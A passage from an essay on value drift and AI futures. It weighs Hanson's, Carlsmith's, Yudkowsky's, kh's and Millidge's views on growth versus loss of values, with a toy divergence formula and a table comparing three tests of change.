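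Hanson can't easily use that answer, because he thinks reason played only a modest part in how values changed. As Carlsmith reads him, he thinks the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and that we should try to control the future as little as they did. People who followed that advice could expect their descendants to horrify them too.

Whether drift is a loss also depends on how broadly one describes the value. In the conversation with Grace, Hanson starts with a liking for one song and broadens it to a liking for hip hop, then for music, and then for anything difficult and expressive. If a grandmother loves hymns and her grandson loves hip hop, the family has lost her love of hymns but kept her love of music. Hanson sees no principle for deciding how broad the description should be. This makes it hard to write values down, though the grandmother may still be quite sure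 that a world with nothing like music in it would be a loss. Grace says much the same about a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger gets bigger.

### What people would want on reflection

Yudkowsky tried to build the difference between growth and loss into an AI's goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. "Extrapolated" refers to this imagined improvement. "Coherent" means the AI gives weight to wishes that the improved people would share, and holds back where their wishes would still conflict.

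By this standard, abolition was growth if slave owners would have supported it after learning and thinking enough. The standard also allows for moral discoveries that nobody alive has made. But no one can carry out the imagined reflection, and the result may depend on its details. A man who reads the philosophers before he meets any slaves may reach different conclusions from a man who meets slaves first. A persuasive enough adviser could also lead him to almost any conclusion and describe the process as reflection.

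The proposal needs people to agree more as they reflect. Suppose that two people's values differ by *d*₀ at the start and that each round of reflection multiplies the difference by *k*:

difference after *r* rounds = *d*₀ × *k*ʳ

Suppose each round of reflection multiplies the difference between two people by *k*. If *k* is 0.8, about a tenth of the original difference is left after ten rounds, but if *k* is 1.2, the difference grows to about six times its original size. The two people reflect just as carefully in both cases, and nobody knows which number is closer to the truth.

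Carlsmith pursues this doubt in a companion essay, *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). He uses "deep atheism" for Yudkowsky's basic view that neither nature nor intelligence as such can be trusted to be good. The deeper version extends this mistrust to other human beings.

According to a standard argument about AI, two sets of values can agree in ordinary life but diverge when a powerful mind pushes them to extremes. A mother who wants her son to be happy and a mother who wants him to feel pleasure will both take him to the beach. With unlimited power, the second may keep him in a tank on a perfect drug. If small differences in values make an AI's ideal future worthless to us, small differences between people might make their ideal futures worthless to one another. The universe your neighbour would consider ideal after a million years of reflection could contain nothing you would care about.

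The usual reply is that people share a brain design and most of their moral starting points, so they should diverge less than an AI would. That is probably right, but it makes the difference between humans and AIs one of degree, as Hanson said. The reply also assumes that one set of values will end up governing everything. If you and your neighbour each controlled half the galaxy, you would lose much less from his having different values.

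### Continuity and replacement

kh's note suggests a way to judge change that doesn't require knowing where reflection ends. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* asks readers to imagine that they must replace themselves with something smarter. They could take a course in linear algebra, or have gene therapy that changes one variant to help them learn. They could also train a new mind from scratch and let it take their place. kh thinks the last choice is far worse unless the reader understands minds extremely well, and compares it to suicide. Humanity faces the same choice, with enhancement as the course or the therapy and AI as the new mind.

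Every baby is a new mind too, which is an obvious difficulty for kh's argument. kh can answer that the person in the comparison is humanity, which has always renewed itself through babies and knows how to raise them. AIs also learn from human culture, as Hanson stresses. kh concedes that AIs would share a meaningful amount of culture with humans, but still calls building an AI a very big step that creates someone totally new.

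Continuity can't be enough on its own. A chain of small steps can lead to strangers, and the work-only minds could crowd out the music-lovers without a break anywhere. The three tests give different verdicts on some familiar cases:

| Change | Would the earlier minds approve at once? | Would they approve after reflection? | Is the process continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave owners' descendants abolish slavery | Mostly no | Probably | Yes |
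| Work-only minds crowd out minds that love music | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A kind AI, trained on human writing, replaces humanity | Mostly no | Disputed | No |

The reflection test works best on the first two cases, where most readers already have a firm opinion. It is the least practical of the three tests, because only the other two check for something people can observe.

Millidge thinks defenders of human enhancement rely on such tests without justifying them. He argues that most past societies would see today's values as a massive regression, just as we might see an AI's. Nobody could disprove our claim to have reflected and moved closer to humanity's extrapolated wishes, because there is no other history to compare with ours and no neutral standard. He sees no reason why the values of enhanced people, or of ordinary ones, would stop drifting. In his view, defenders can avoid this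 problem only by assuming that whatever future humans come to value is correct, and then they should assume the same about an AI's values.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* distinguishes how a society should develop from how it is likely to develop. If an AI that wants only tiny molecular squiggles replaced our society, that wouldn't show we had wanted squiggles all along, even if the replacement had been likely from the start. But if people thought carefully, learned more, became better by their own standards and then decided to make squiggles, kh finds it plausible that squiggles were the right thing to make.

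That answers the objection that any change in values would be acceptable. A patient who changes her mind after reading about an operation is in a different position from one who wakes up to find that the surgeon has already operated. But this difference doesn't show that human values have usually changed in the first way. If Hanson is right that reason contributed little, many past changes happened to people much as the operation happened to the second patient, and enhanced humans would have to do better than their ancestors.

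AIs could also reflect, and one that had learned from human arguments might continue them in good faith. But kh fears a handover after which people's objections no longer count. Enhanced children would grow up over twenty years among parents, teachers and voters who could argue with them and sometimes win. An AI could also develop among such people, but only if its makers kept people able to refuse the next step in its development.
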